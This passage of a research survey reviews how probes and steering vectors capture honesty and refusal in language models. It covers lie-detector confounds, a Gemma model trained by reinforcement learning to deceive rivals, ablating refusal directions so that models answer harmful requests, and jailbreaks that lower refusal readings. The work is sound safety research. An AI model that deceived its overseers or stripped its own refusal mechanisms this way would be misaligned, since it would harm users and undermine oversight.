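Some researchers try to remove confounds when they write the texts. *Persona Non Grata* matches the texts in each pair for length, topic and sentence structure. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) contrasts alternative answers to the same question, so that much of the shared content cancels out. Without such care, the features can carry over content from the texts. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) took its features for formality from a corpus of news articles and government proceedings. When it used them to make a model write formal reviews, the model repeated "president of the Senate"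 in a loop.

The confounds in honesty data are harder to spot. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* that several published probes were trained on data in which the system prompt (the instruction that precedes a conversation) predicts the label. Honest replies follow one prompt and dishonest replies another, so a probe can succeed by recognising the prompt.

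Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes on data in which truth conflicted with some other property. In one test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke the formatting instruction, while the false answer, "[11]", followed it. A second test used misleading examples to make false answers more probable than true ones, and a third had the model play a character who privately held a false belief. All eight probes failed at least one test. A probe that the researchers trained on simple facts, including answers that conflict with an instruction, passed all three. They designed it after seeing why the others failed, so its success on their tests is weaker evidence that it can handle confounds they didn't think of.

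Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied a game in which a model sees a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally but report the opposite to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit is always the answer the model should give, so a probe trained only on those conversations could have learned to detect either one. Jayabahu tested such a probe on a version of Gemma 2 9B that reinforcement learning had taught to deceive rivals every time. On rival conversations its AUROC was 0.006, so it ranked the cases almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

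Someone who saw only the 0.006 might conclude that the model had hidden or lost the truth. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the confound, since the better probe also had about twice as many examples, and the prompt states the bit outright. Confounded data also doesn't always give the wrong direction. The ally-only probe scored 0.815 and 0.969 in two models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit.

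Some changes to the data matter much less. *Did you lie?* (2026) trains probes on a model's activations as it answers a yes-or-no question about whether it has just lied. Asking instead whether its previous answer was honest or truthful lowered the median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest replies) only from 0.82 to 0.79. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses 34 pairs of honest and dishonest system prompts with different framings, so it can measure the effect of wording separately from that of the type of deception.

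### Adding, ablating and training a direction

There are two standard ways to intervene with a direction. If $\hat v$ is the unit vector for honesty, a researcher can add it with strength $\alpha$ or ablate it:

$$h' = h + \alpha \hat v \qquad \text{or} \qquad h' = h - (\hat v \cdot h)\,\hat v$$

Suppose the honesty reading $\hat v \cdot h$ is 3. Adding the direction with $\alpha = 5$ raises the reading to 8, and ablating the direction sets it to 0. Addition moves all activations by the same amount, so the difference between honest and dishonest replies remains, whereas ablation removes that difference along $\hat v$. Following common practice, Wollschläger and colleagues add or subtract a direction at one layer but ablate it at every layer. They apply both operations at every token.

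Ablation sets the component along $\hat v$ to 0, which isn't necessarily a neutral value. If dishonest replies average 2 and honest ones 6, 0 is typical of neither. Siu and colleagues include a version that instead sets the component to the average for the negative examples, which here are the dishonest replies, with an average of 2.

Wollschläger and colleagues also use these operations to train a direction by gradient descent, starting from a random vector and keeping the model's parameters fixed. The loss has three parts. The first penalizes refusing harmful requests when the vector is ablated, the second penalizes answering harmless requests when it is added, and the third penalizes changes that ablation makes to the model's next-token probabilities on harmless requests. They measure those changes by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical.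 An honesty version would use truthful and false replies as the targets.

The penalty seems to reduce side effects it doesn't directly measure. In all seven models that Wollschläger and colleagues tested, ablating the difference-in-means direction for refusal lowered TruthfulQA scores, by 5.6 points on average, compared with 3.1 points for the trained direction. The remaining loss shows a typical weakness of the method, which protects only what the penalty covers. The trained direction also isn't a fully independent estimate, because the researchers generated the target replies by steering with the difference-in-means direction.

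### Dictionaries and repeated erasure

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels. It converts an activation into a long list $f$ of mostly zero feature strengths and then tries to rebuild the activation from them:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Training reduces the squared error between $h$ and $\hat h$ while penalising feature strengths that are large or too often nonzero. Each column of $W_d$ is a direction, and the columns usually far outnumber the activation's dimensions.

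Deciding which of these features stand for honesty still requires labels. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* uses labelled outputs for this step, so a confound in the labels can make it select the wrong features. The dictionary may also split honesty among several features, or have none for it. Because $\hat h$ is never a perfect copy of $h$, replacing $h$ with $\hat h$ changes the model's output even before any steering. The same paper therefore compares its steered outputs with outputs from the same sparse pathway at steering strength 0. Steering features that work as intended can also change unrelated concepts, as *From Isolation to Entanglement* found.

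Repeated erasure tests whether information about honesty remains after a direction is removed. In iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, a researcher trains a probe for honesty, removes the component along its vector from every activation, and trains another probe on what is left. If the new probe still works, the removed direction did not contain all the honesty information. Repeating these steps produces a series of orthogonal directions, and probe accuracy should fall towards chance as less of the information remains. Ying and colleagues found several truth directions this way, each accurate on its own.

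LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), from Belrose and colleagues in 2023, erases a concept in a single calculation. A linear probe can't beat a constant guess if the honest and dishonest activations have the same average, so LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible in the least-squares sense. INLP is less reliable for complete erasure, but Ying and colleagues used it because it yields separate directions.

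Both methods have limits. Erasure prevents only linear probes from detecting a property, so a nonlinear layer might still recover it. If honest replies in the contrast data are longer than dishonest ones, erasing "honesty" will also erase some information about length. And a probe's failure after erasure doesn't show whether the model was using the erased direction to write its replies.

### Prediction and causation

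A probe for honesty can be accurate because the information is present in the activations, even if no later layer uses it. A probe for whether a user's message is in French would presumably work too, but pushing an activation along that probe's direction might not make the model answer in French. To find out whether a direction affects the model's behaviour, a researcher has to change the activation along it and observe the result.

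Ying and colleagues did this with truth directions in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They took 1,024 factual questions, paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, and measured how steering changed the difference in log-probability between them. Steering with directions specific to one kind of truth increased the difference by 0.05 on average. Steering with a general direction decreased it by 0.07, even though that direction predicted truth across all the kinds they studied. They suggest that the general direction is a mixture of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the output. The effects are small (a change of 0.05 multiplies the odds by about 1.05), and the questions covered only factual knowledge, so the general direction might do better elsewhere.

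A vector can also change the behaviour for the wrong reason. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) studied a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that accepted every inference as valid, including "Alice is married to Bob, so Alice is married to Alice". They subtracted the average activation on the model's failures from the average on its successes, and added the result at a late layer. Accuracy rose to 100% on the problems the model had got wrong. But it fell from 99.6% to 40.4% on valid inferences that the model already handled well, because the steered model called many of them contradictions. The vector had mostly made the model favour the answer "contradiction". A principal-component vector had the same fault and lowered accuracy on the valid inferences to 44.2%.

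This collapse was seen in one small model. In a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering raised accuracy on the valid inferences from 45.2% to 74.2%, though the model's low starting accuracy makes it a poor test case. An honesty vector could easily have the same fault. If the truthful answer to most of its training questions is "no", the vector may improve a truthfulness score by making "no" more likely. Testing it on held-out questions whose truthful answer is usually "yes" would reveal this, but testing it on unrelated trivia might not.

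### Many vectors for one behaviour

Even a vector that passes a causal test may be one of many that would. Venkatesh and Kurapath start from a linear approximation. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's output scores with respect to the activation at one layer. For a small push,

$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$$

If some nonzero vector $n$ satisfies $Jn = 0$, then $v + n$ and $v$ have the same effect on the output, to this approximation. The same is true of $v$ plus any multiple of $n$, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent, and no amount of data on the model's outputs could single out one of them.

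It is less clear whether real models have many such directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that the activations occupy only 57 dimensions in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 139 in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They base these estimates on how activations vary across 200 prompts, and don't measure $J$. If each prompt supplies one activation, the measured variation can span at most 199 dimensions in any model.

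They compared steering with $v$ against steering with $v$ plus a random unit vector orthogonal to it, for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. Scores for the intended trait differed by 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average, below their cutoff of 0.2 for a negligible difference. But this test adds a random vector to $v$ without replacing it, so $v$ could still produce the entire steering effect.

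The added vector also changes the output. In a separate test with orthogonal vectors as long as $v$, Venkatesh and Kurapath report that the addition changed the next-token scores less than $v$ did in "several" Llama conditions, which implies that it changed them at least as much in others. So the trait score stayed nearly the same while other aspects of the output changed. If $v$ is an honesty vector, harmlessness could be one of those aspects.

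*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* also compares the difference in means with a principal component for the same trait. The cosine similarity between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores they produced differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. This is more direct evidence that a trait's steering vector is not unique, although two vectors that both have little effect would also produce similar scores. Truthfulness is the least convincing case. In another test, adding the orthogonal vector changed the truthfulness score by about 0.7 standard deviations, which the paper attributes to noise in the classifier. The contrast data for truthfulness are also doubtful, because one pair asks for an accurate summary of an event and for plausible made-up details, which contrasts reporting with fiction as much as honesty with lying.

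*I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*, a 2024 forum post, describes a more extreme case. Its author started with a vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python when added at layer 8. The author then used gradient descent to find another vector that produced similar activations at layer 16 but was orthogonal to the first, and repeated the search, requiring each new vector to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones. The model's activations have 2,048 dimensions, and more than 800 of the resulting vectors still made it write code, mostly in Python. The effect carried over to other prompts.

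These vectors had to be much longer than the original vector, which had a length of 7. When the author shortened some of them to that length, the model refused the test request as it normally would. They might all work through a single direction $g$. The squared cosines of orthogonal vectors with $g$ can't sum to more than 1, so if 800 vectors had equal shares, each would have a cosine of at most 0.035 with $g$ and would have to be at least 28 times as long as a vector along $g$ to push equally far in that direction.

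That would explain the vectors' lengths but not the effect of averaging them. If each one pushed the activation equally far along $g$, their average would push just as far, and the model should still write code. Instead, the average of the first 20 produced an ordinary refusal. The author considers whether the model stores a common feature redundantly or the search found vectors that the model would never produce itself, but finds neither explanation fully convincing. The post shows that a search can find many orthogonal vectors with the same effect, but not that the model normally uses hundreds of directions for code.

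Differences in length don't affect the comparison in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, by Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), which tests role vectors against a sycophancy vector of the same length. A role vector is a model's average activation when playing a character, such as a sceptic or a judge, minus its average as the default assistant. The sycophancy vector is a difference-in-means vector built from about 2,000 labelled questions. All the role vectors had absolute cosine similarities below 0.17 with it. Even so, the vectors for three critical roles (Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge) reduced sycophancy on average 68% as much as the sycophancy vector did in Gemma 2 27B, and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B. Sycophancy was measured by how much more probable the answer matching the user's stated opinion was in the model's output.

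The Gemma result is stronger evidence than the Qwen result, despite the lower figure. Random vectors of the same length barely changed sycophancy in Gemma. In Qwen they reduced it by an average of 0.76 on the log-probability scale, compared with 1.93 for the three roles, so some of Qwen's 98% may be a reaction to any large change in the activations. A small overlap with the sycophancy vector can't explain the Gemma result either. The critical roles' cosines with that vector were zero or positive, so any overlap would have increased sycophancy, but the role vectors reduced it. Clearly different directions therefore affected the same behaviour, though they may still act through a shared mechanism in later layers.

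### What an angle can still show

If many vectors can steer honesty and many can steer harmlessness, the angle between an honesty vector and a harmlessness vector depends partly on which two a researcher extracted. Suppose that $a$ steers only honesty, $b$ steers only harmlessness, $n$ affects neither, and all three are orthogonal unit vectors. Then $a + n$ and $b + n$ steer the model just as $a$ and $b$ do, but their cosine similarity is 0.5 instead of 0. For $a + n$ and $b - n$, it is −0.5. A researcher could therefore call the objectives independent, aligned or opposed depending on the pair, even though all three pairs have the same effect on behaviour.

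Real vectors for the same property can differ by similar amounts. In four of Jayabahu's reward-trained models, a probe trained on allies and one trained on both allies and rivals had a cosine similarity of only 0.53 to 0.59 at the last layer, though both were meant to read the same bit. Plain cosine similarity also has other faults, which Ying and colleagues correct using the covariance of the activations.

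Someone who favors using angles can reply that good practice rules out most other explanations for a measured angle. Taking both vectors from the same prompts, layer and token position keeps a difference in the data from being mistaken for a difference between objectives. Keeping the direction fixed also helps when comparing several conditions. Jayabahu tested 14 variants of a system prompt on one Llama model with unchanged parameters. A single probe from a reference prompt had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival conversations across all the variants. Probes refitted for each variant ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which on its own would suggest a large change in how the model represents the truth.

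Another check is to estimate the honesty direction with several methods. If difference in means, a probe and a gradient-trained vector all give an honesty direction at nearly the same angle to the harmlessness direction, that angle is less likely to be an artifact of one method. But methods that use the same data can also agree because they share a confound. In the example with longer honest replies, the difference in means, the principal component and the probe all tilted towards length.

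Causal tests on held-out data can then remove many of the remaining candidates. Siu and colleagues search the layers between 25% and 80% of a model's depth, keep the direction that works best on validation data, and by default discard any that changes the output too much on ordinary instructions. A limit on vector length would exclude the long code-writing vectors, and a comparison with random vectors of the same length would reveal a model whose output changes whichever vector is added, as Qwen's did. Yuan and Vlachos's test would catch a vector that only favours one answer.

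These checks rule out some vectors, but more than one can still pass. The Gemma role vectors worked at the same length as the sycophancy vector, on mostly held-out questions, and did better than random vectors. A study could therefore report the range of angles across all the honesty and harmlessness vectors that pass, and test each pair directly for interference. Representational independence is one such test, but it too applies only to the chosen pair of vectors.

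## Harmlessness: recognising harm and refusing

To measure the angle between honesty and harmlessness, researchers need a vector for harmlessness, and they usually use one that controls refusal. But refusing well takes two steps. If a user asks the medical assistant how many sleeping pills would kill someone, the assistant has to recognise that the question is dangerous and then decline to give the number. A model could represent these steps along different directions, and an honesty vector could be orthogonal to one direction while overlapping with the other.

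### The single-direction claim

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They used 128 harmful requests from four safety datasets and 128 everyday instructions from Alpaca, a dataset for teaching models to follow instructions. They computed the difference in means between the two sets at every layer, for each token that the chat template (the fixed markers around a user's message) places after the request. They then kept the vector that worked best on 32 other requests of each kind.

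Ablating this vector lowered refusal rates on 100 harmful test requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

Their measurements suggest that the direction isn't strictly necessary for refusal in some models. After the ablation, attacks on Llama 2 7B succeeded 79.9% of the time without its default system prompt but only 22.6% with it, so something other than the ablated direction could still produce refusals. In Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference.

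It also isn't clear what the vector represents. The models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so the difference in means mixes the contrast between harmful and harmless requests with the contrast between refusing and answering. In the yoga reply, the vector may have made Gemma treat yoga as dangerous, or it may have triggered a refusal that Gemma then justified.

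### Harm at the end of the request, refusal at the end of the template

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked at cases where harmfulness and refusal don't occur together, namely harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. In Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B, they read activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the template, just before the reply begins. Attention gives both tokens access to the whole request.

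At the last token of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests that the model answered were on average closer to other harmful requests than to harmless ones, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to other harmless ones. At the last of the template tokens that follow the request, activations instead grouped by whether the model refused, though in Llama 2 this happened only in the later layers. Omitting these template tokens lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and by 15 to 17 percentage points in the other two models. Zhao and colleagues infer that refusal forms at those tokens, although a model might also refuse less because its training rarely included requests without them.

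The difference in means at each token position gave a harm direction and a refusal direction. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.1 in Llama 2. By itself, this is weak evidence that the two are separate, partly because the vectors come from different token positions.

Steering gave better evidence, but only after Zhao and colleagues changed the task. Both directions could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harm direction reached a refusal rate of 94% at its best layer and the refusal direction reached 100%, but the harm direction was much less effective in the other two models. To tell the directions apart, the researchers added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, with instructions to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The right answer for a harmless request is "No", which is also the kind of word that begins a refusal. A vector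 that only triggers refusals should therefore leave the answer as "No", while one that makes the request seem harmful should change it to "Certainly".

Pushing along the harm direction changed "No" to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction mostly left "No" in place. For harmful requests, pushing against the harm direction changed "Certainly" to "No", but pushing against the refusal direction did not. The results were similar with other models and other wordings of the question.

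This is good evidence that the harm direction does more than trigger refusals, since a vector that only triggered refusals would have favoured "No". The test also shows that the two directions have different effects, but it doesn't show that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged. If the refusal vector made a request seem slightly more harmful but favoured the word "No" much more strongly, the answer would still be "No".

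Zhao and colleagues also compared the two readings on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal reading but left the harm reading high, while those that relied on persuasion sometimes lowered both. The two readings also diverged on plain harmful requests that the models answered. In Llama 2, the harm reading correctly classified 93.9% of these requests, so the model had usually detected the harm but answered anyway. The figures were 59.3% for Llama 3 and 54.6% for Qwen 2, so many of their failures began with not detecting the harm.

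A fine-tuning experiment separates recognising harm from refusing less clearly than it first seems to. After training on up to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, a model began answering new harmful requests, yet its harm reading hardly changed. But Zhao and colleagues report a similar result for the refusal reading, so that reading may also fail to track whether the model refuses.

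### More than one direction for refusal

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, counted directions by examining what safety training changes. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks and compared its activations before and after. At each layer they fitted a linear map

$$x_{\text{after}} \approx W x_{\text{before}} + b$$

and applied singular value decomposition to $W - I$. This produces a set of orthogonal directions, ranked by how much the change in an activation depends on its position along each one. The number of directions needed to account for a chosen share of the change was 1 in the first ten layers and highest around layer 20. These figures are for supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example replies. With a method that trains on pairs of better and worse replies, the number kept rising until the last layer.

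The top-ranked direction predicted refusals well in later layers. Some lower-ranked directions responded to the wording of jailbreaks. At layer 14, one was most sensitive to words such as "imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical", and another to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play prompts. Pan and colleagues found that the "fictional" direction reduced the top direction at layer 25 and the "ChatGPT" direction increased it, though each effect was about a fifth as large as that of layer 14's top direction. Ablating another lower-ranked direction removed the newly learned refusals for one family of jailbreaks but not for the others.

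The directions at layer 14 are orthogonal by construction, yet several of them influence the same direction 11 layers later. The method captures only what the extra training changed, so if Llama could already recognise dangerous subjects, as Pan and colleagues expect, that ability would not appear among these directions.

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for whole regions of refusal directions. They trained orthogonal unit vectors $b_1, \dots, b_n$ so that every combination

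$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

would raise the probability of refusal when added and lower it when ablated. These combinations form a cone. To test each cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and ablated them one at a time. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions had little effect. Larger Qwen models held up better than smaller ones, possibly because their activations have more dimensions (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the smallest).

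These directions are unlikely to all work through a single one, as the orthogonal code-writing vectors might. Suppose only one direction $g$ matters and the refusal signal lies entirely along it. Ablating a vector whose cosine with $g$ is $c$ then removes a share $c^2$ of the signal. For five orthogonal vectors, these shares add up to at most 1, so ablating one would remove at most 20% of the signal on average. This argument has a gap, because activations can also have a large component that is the same for every request. If a vector overlaps with that component, ablating it also adds a roughly constant shift, which could move the activation a long way along $g$.

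Representationally independent directions are harder to explain with a single $g$. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for them one at a time, requiring each to be independent of the difference-in-means direction and of those already found. Each new direction tended to affect refusal less than the one before, but more than a random vector did. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several together had a larger effect than ablating fewer, while combining difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no improvement. They conclude that several independent mechanisms produce refusal, but one mechanism spread over several directions could give the same pattern. They also trained every direction on the same target replies, which they acknowledge may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

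### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to safety. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of request in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and an older Qwen 7B. Each direction was the difference in mean activations between 32 requests of one category and 32 harmless requests. Some categories concern harm, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others cover incomplete requests, tasks beyond the model's abilities, and questions that treat the model as a person.

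In Gemma, most pairs of directions for different categories had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were close to 0. Two directions estimated from different requests in the same category had cosine similarities of about 0.95 or higher, so sampling noise can't explain the differences between categories. The directions formed two groups, one for safety and content policy and one for requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities.

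Subtracting the same average from two categories can produce a cosine of 0.5 between their refusal directions, even if the two kinds of refusal share no substantial component. Joad and colleagues subtracted the average for a common pool of harmless requests in 10 of the 11 categories. If the averages for two of these categories are as far from each other as each is from the harmless average, the three points form an equilateral triangle. The angle at the harmless corner is then 60 degrees, which gives a cosine of exactly 0.5.

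Steering provides better evidence of a shared effect. On 200 test prompts, half harmful and half harmless, the unsteered models refused 50% of each kind by design. With strong steering, Gemma refused at least 92% of each kind, whichever direction was used. Joad and colleagues describe the directions as acting like a single control knob and differing mainly in how the model phrases its refusal. For example, when asked how to steal money from an old lady, the model replied that an AI can't steal when steered with the direction for questions that treat it as a person, and that it didn't understand when steered with the direction for incomplete requests.

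For each direction, a language model sorted the replies to 25 harmful requests into types. The table gives the most common type and its share of the replies for five of the directions.

| Steering direction | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as a person | Limits of an AI (100%) | Safety (48%) | Safety (64%) |
| Incomplete request | Unclear request (76%) | Unclear request (60%) | No refusal (60%) |
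| Beyond the model's abilities | Limits of an AI (100%) | Unclear request (40%) | Limits of an AI (84%) |
| Hate speech | Safety (72%) | Safety (88%) | Safety (100%) |
| Unqualified advice | Safety (100%) | Safety (88%) | Safety (100%) |

The control-knob description fits Gemma best. In Qwen, steering along the direction for incomplete requests didn't increase refusals, which stayed at about 50%. Even in Gemma, the directions may have similar effects partly because the steering is so strong. Their effects can't differ much once the model refuses almost everything. When Joad and colleagues reduced the strength from 100 to 30, the direction for questions that treat Gemma as a person and the direction for over-refusal both led it to refuse 95% of harmful prompts, but the first led it to refuse 38% of harmless prompts and the second 65%. These results warrant some caution because they don't exactly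 match the main results at a strength of 100, but they suggest that the choice of direction can affect how often a model refuses, as well as how it phrases the refusal.

The ablation results also suggest a common component. In Gemma, ablating the direction for a single category removed at most 14.1% of refusals, but ablating a direction estimated from all 11 categories removed 81.1%. The low single-category figures are hard to reconcile with another finding in the paper, that ablating a safety direction sharply reduced safety refusals.

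Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to look for features that several kinds of refusal share. For each category, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones. At each of three layers in Gemma, almost 900 features were in the top 1,000 for every category. Some overlap was likely anyway, because the cutoff is generous and most categories were compared with the same harmless requests. But steering with only ten features per category made Gemma refuse more often, while random sets of features had much weaker effects.

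Zhao and colleagues report that refusal directions are similar across kinds of harm. This mostly fits with these results, because the safety directions in Gemma form one group. A result from Joad and colleagues fits less well. They read activations just before the reply, where Zhao and colleagues found mainly refusal. The direction separating refused from answered harmless requests had a cosine of only about 0.10 with the direction separating refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones. If refusal dominated both contrasts, the cosine should be much higher. A "refusal direction" made from harmful and harmless requests therefore probably still contains a lot of information about harm, even at the last tokens before the reply.

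### How the harm signal grows through the layers

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, tracked harmfulness in the activations of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At every layer, they used linear discriminant analysis to find the direction that best separates harmful from harmless prompts, then measured the cosine similarity between that direction and the activation at the last token. They report that the similarity for harmful prompts starts near 0 in about the first 8 layers of Llama 3.1 8B and rises steadily to 0.4 or more, while for harmless prompts it stays flat or fluctuates.

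The signal grew earlier and more steadily for jailbreaks than for social stereotypes. For jailbreaks, it first passed a threshold at around layer 7, and the cosine increased in 83% of the steps from one layer to the next. For social stereotypes, it passed the threshold at around layer 19, and the cosine increased in 58% of steps, not much above the 50% expected if it rose and fell at random. A classifier built on these curves did worse than the best dedicated safety classifier on two test sets. Mohammad and Bayazıt attribute this to harms that depend on context.

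They fitted a new direction at every layer, so a rising curve means that harm becomes easier to separate with depth, not that one fixed component keeps growing. Their theoretical argument assumes that harmful prompts move further along the harm direction at later layers, so it doesn't explain the rise.

Pan and colleagues found a related pattern in their safety-trained Llama. Its directions stopped getting better at predicting refusal after about layer 15, but their predictions became more confident in later layers. In that model, the later layers seem to strengthen a decision that the middle layers have largely made.

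Mohammad and Bayazıt report that directions fitted to different random splits of their data had cosines above 0.97 at every layer. This shows that they had enough data, but splits of one dataset share its topics and wording. Joad and colleagues compared directions from different sources. Their direction from XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that look harmful, had an average cosine of 0.70 with directions from their larger training pool. A study that uses one dataset for harm and another for honesty should therefore check whether the angle between its vectors changes when it replaces either dataset.

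Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, controlled for wording by testing Falcon-Mamba on harmful and harmless requests with matching sentence structure and vocabulary. This 7-billion-parameter model passes information along the text through a running state instead of attention. A classifier given only such surface features had an AUROC of 0.54, close to guessing. A linear probe on what a layer adds to the residual stream reached 0.99, so it must have used more than those features. When they held out the hardest category of requests from training, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.78, which suggests that it had partly learned particular kinds of harm.

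In the same experiments, the probe's direction detected harm well but didn't control refusal when Bosco and Srinivasan added it to activations. The difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests did control refusal, so here too the vector that best measured a property differed from the one that best changed behaviour.

### What a comparison has to specify

Researchers who compare harmlessness with honesty or helpfulness need to specify whether they mean recognising harm or refusing. For recognition, they should read the activation at the end of the request and check that steering changes the model's judgement of harm, as Zhao and colleagues did. For refusal, they should read the activation just before the reply and compare requests the model refuses with similarly harmful ones it answers. The kind of request also matters, because a direction derived from hate speech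 requests may not represent refusals of medical questions.

The choice determines what a result would mean for the medical assistant. If an honesty vector interferes with refusal, the assistant may start declining questions that it still recognises as safe. If the vector interferes with harm recognition, the assistant may misjudge which questions are dangerous, and it could also omit warnings that depend on that judgement.

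Neither comparison covers all of harmlessness, which, for Askell and colleagues, also includes taking care with risky advice. An assistant can fail at this while answering an acceptable question, for example by giving the correct maximum dose of a sleeping pill but not warning that it is dangerous with alcohol. The directions above come from contrasts between requests, or between refusing and answering, so they may reveal little about harm that arises in the answer.

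## Honesty: truth, lying and sycophancy

Honesty is as ambiguous as harmlessness, because researchers use the word for three properties: making true statements, not lying and not being sycophantic. Suppose the maximum dose of a sleeping pill is 10 milligrams. An assistant that learned a wrong figure in training and answers "20" makes a false statement but isn't lying, because its answer matches the dose its activations encode. An assistant whose activations encode the right dose is lying if it answers "20" anyway, perhaps because its instructions reward selling more pills. An assistant that answers "10" but switches to "20" when the user objects is being sycophantic.

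An engineer can fix one of these faults without fixing the others. More accurate training data would teach the misinformed assistant the right dose, but it wouldn't stop another assistant from misreporting a dose it already represents correctly. Making an assistant harder to sway helps it keep correct answers when users wrongly object, but also makes it less likely to accept valid corrections. Anyone comparing an honesty vector with a harmlessness vector therefore needs to know which property the honesty data captured.

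### Steering towards true answers

Li and colleagues targeted the truth of the answer itself when they introduced inference-time intervention in 2023. They took 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, which labels each answer true or false regardless of what the model represents. For every attention head in LLaMA 7B, they trained a probe to predict the label from the head's output at the last token. Many heads did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3% on held-out pairs. They then shifted the output $z$ of each of the best heads to

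$$z' = z + \alpha s v$$

Here $v$ is the direction of the difference between the head's mean outputs on true and false answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along $v$, so $\alpha$ is the size of the shift in standard deviations. A search over settings led to 48 heads and $\alpha = 15$. The added term is the same for every question and every token, so an engineer can store it as a constant in the model's parameters.

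Li and colleagues scored each method by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. LLaMA scored 30.5% without steering, 42.3% when steered along the difference in means, 34.8% along the probes' own vectors and 31.2% along random directions, so the gain depended on the steering direction. In a separate comparison, putting example answers in the prompt scored 49.5%, steering scored 43.5%, and combining the two scored 51.4%.

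Steering also made answers less informative. In Vicuna, an assistant built on LLaMA, it raised the truthful share of answers from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the combined score for truthfulness and informativeness rose only from 51.5% to 74.0%. Dividing the combined score by the truthful share implies that the informative share fell from about 93% to 84%.

TruthfulQA's questions are about popular misconceptions, so a vector that only made the model reject familiar claims could do well on it. The vectors probably do more than that, because they also helped on ordinary knowledge tests without retuning. Accuracy rose from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and from 46.6% to 51.3% on questions people had typed into Google.

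### Saying what the model represents as true

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (Góral, Winkels and Basart, 2025) uses the MASK benchmark to study lying. MASK treats a model's answer to a neutral question about a fact as its belief, then pressures the model to claim something else. It counts a reply as honest if it matches the neutral answer, even if both are wrong.

At each layer, Góral and colleagues took the principal component of the differences between honest and dishonest examples. They added these vectors at every layer $\ell$ with a strength that follows a bell curve,

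$$\alpha_\ell = \exp\left(-\frac{(\ell-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the layer with the strongest push and $\sigma$ sets how widely the push spreads. This beat both no steering and steering at one layer in six of seven models. Honesty in Llama 3.1 8B rose from 20.8 to 38.0. In Qwen 2.5 7B, steering at a single layer lowered honesty from 27.0 to 24.4, while the bell curve raised it to 33.9. Mistral 7B was the exception, with 40.7 for a single layer and 32.9 for the bell curve.

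The absolute gains may be somewhat inflated, because Góral and colleagues tuned the settings on a quarter of MASK and reported scores for the whole benchmark. Most of Llama's failures remained. Still, the study shows that pushing a model's activations can change what it reports under pressure without teaching it new facts.

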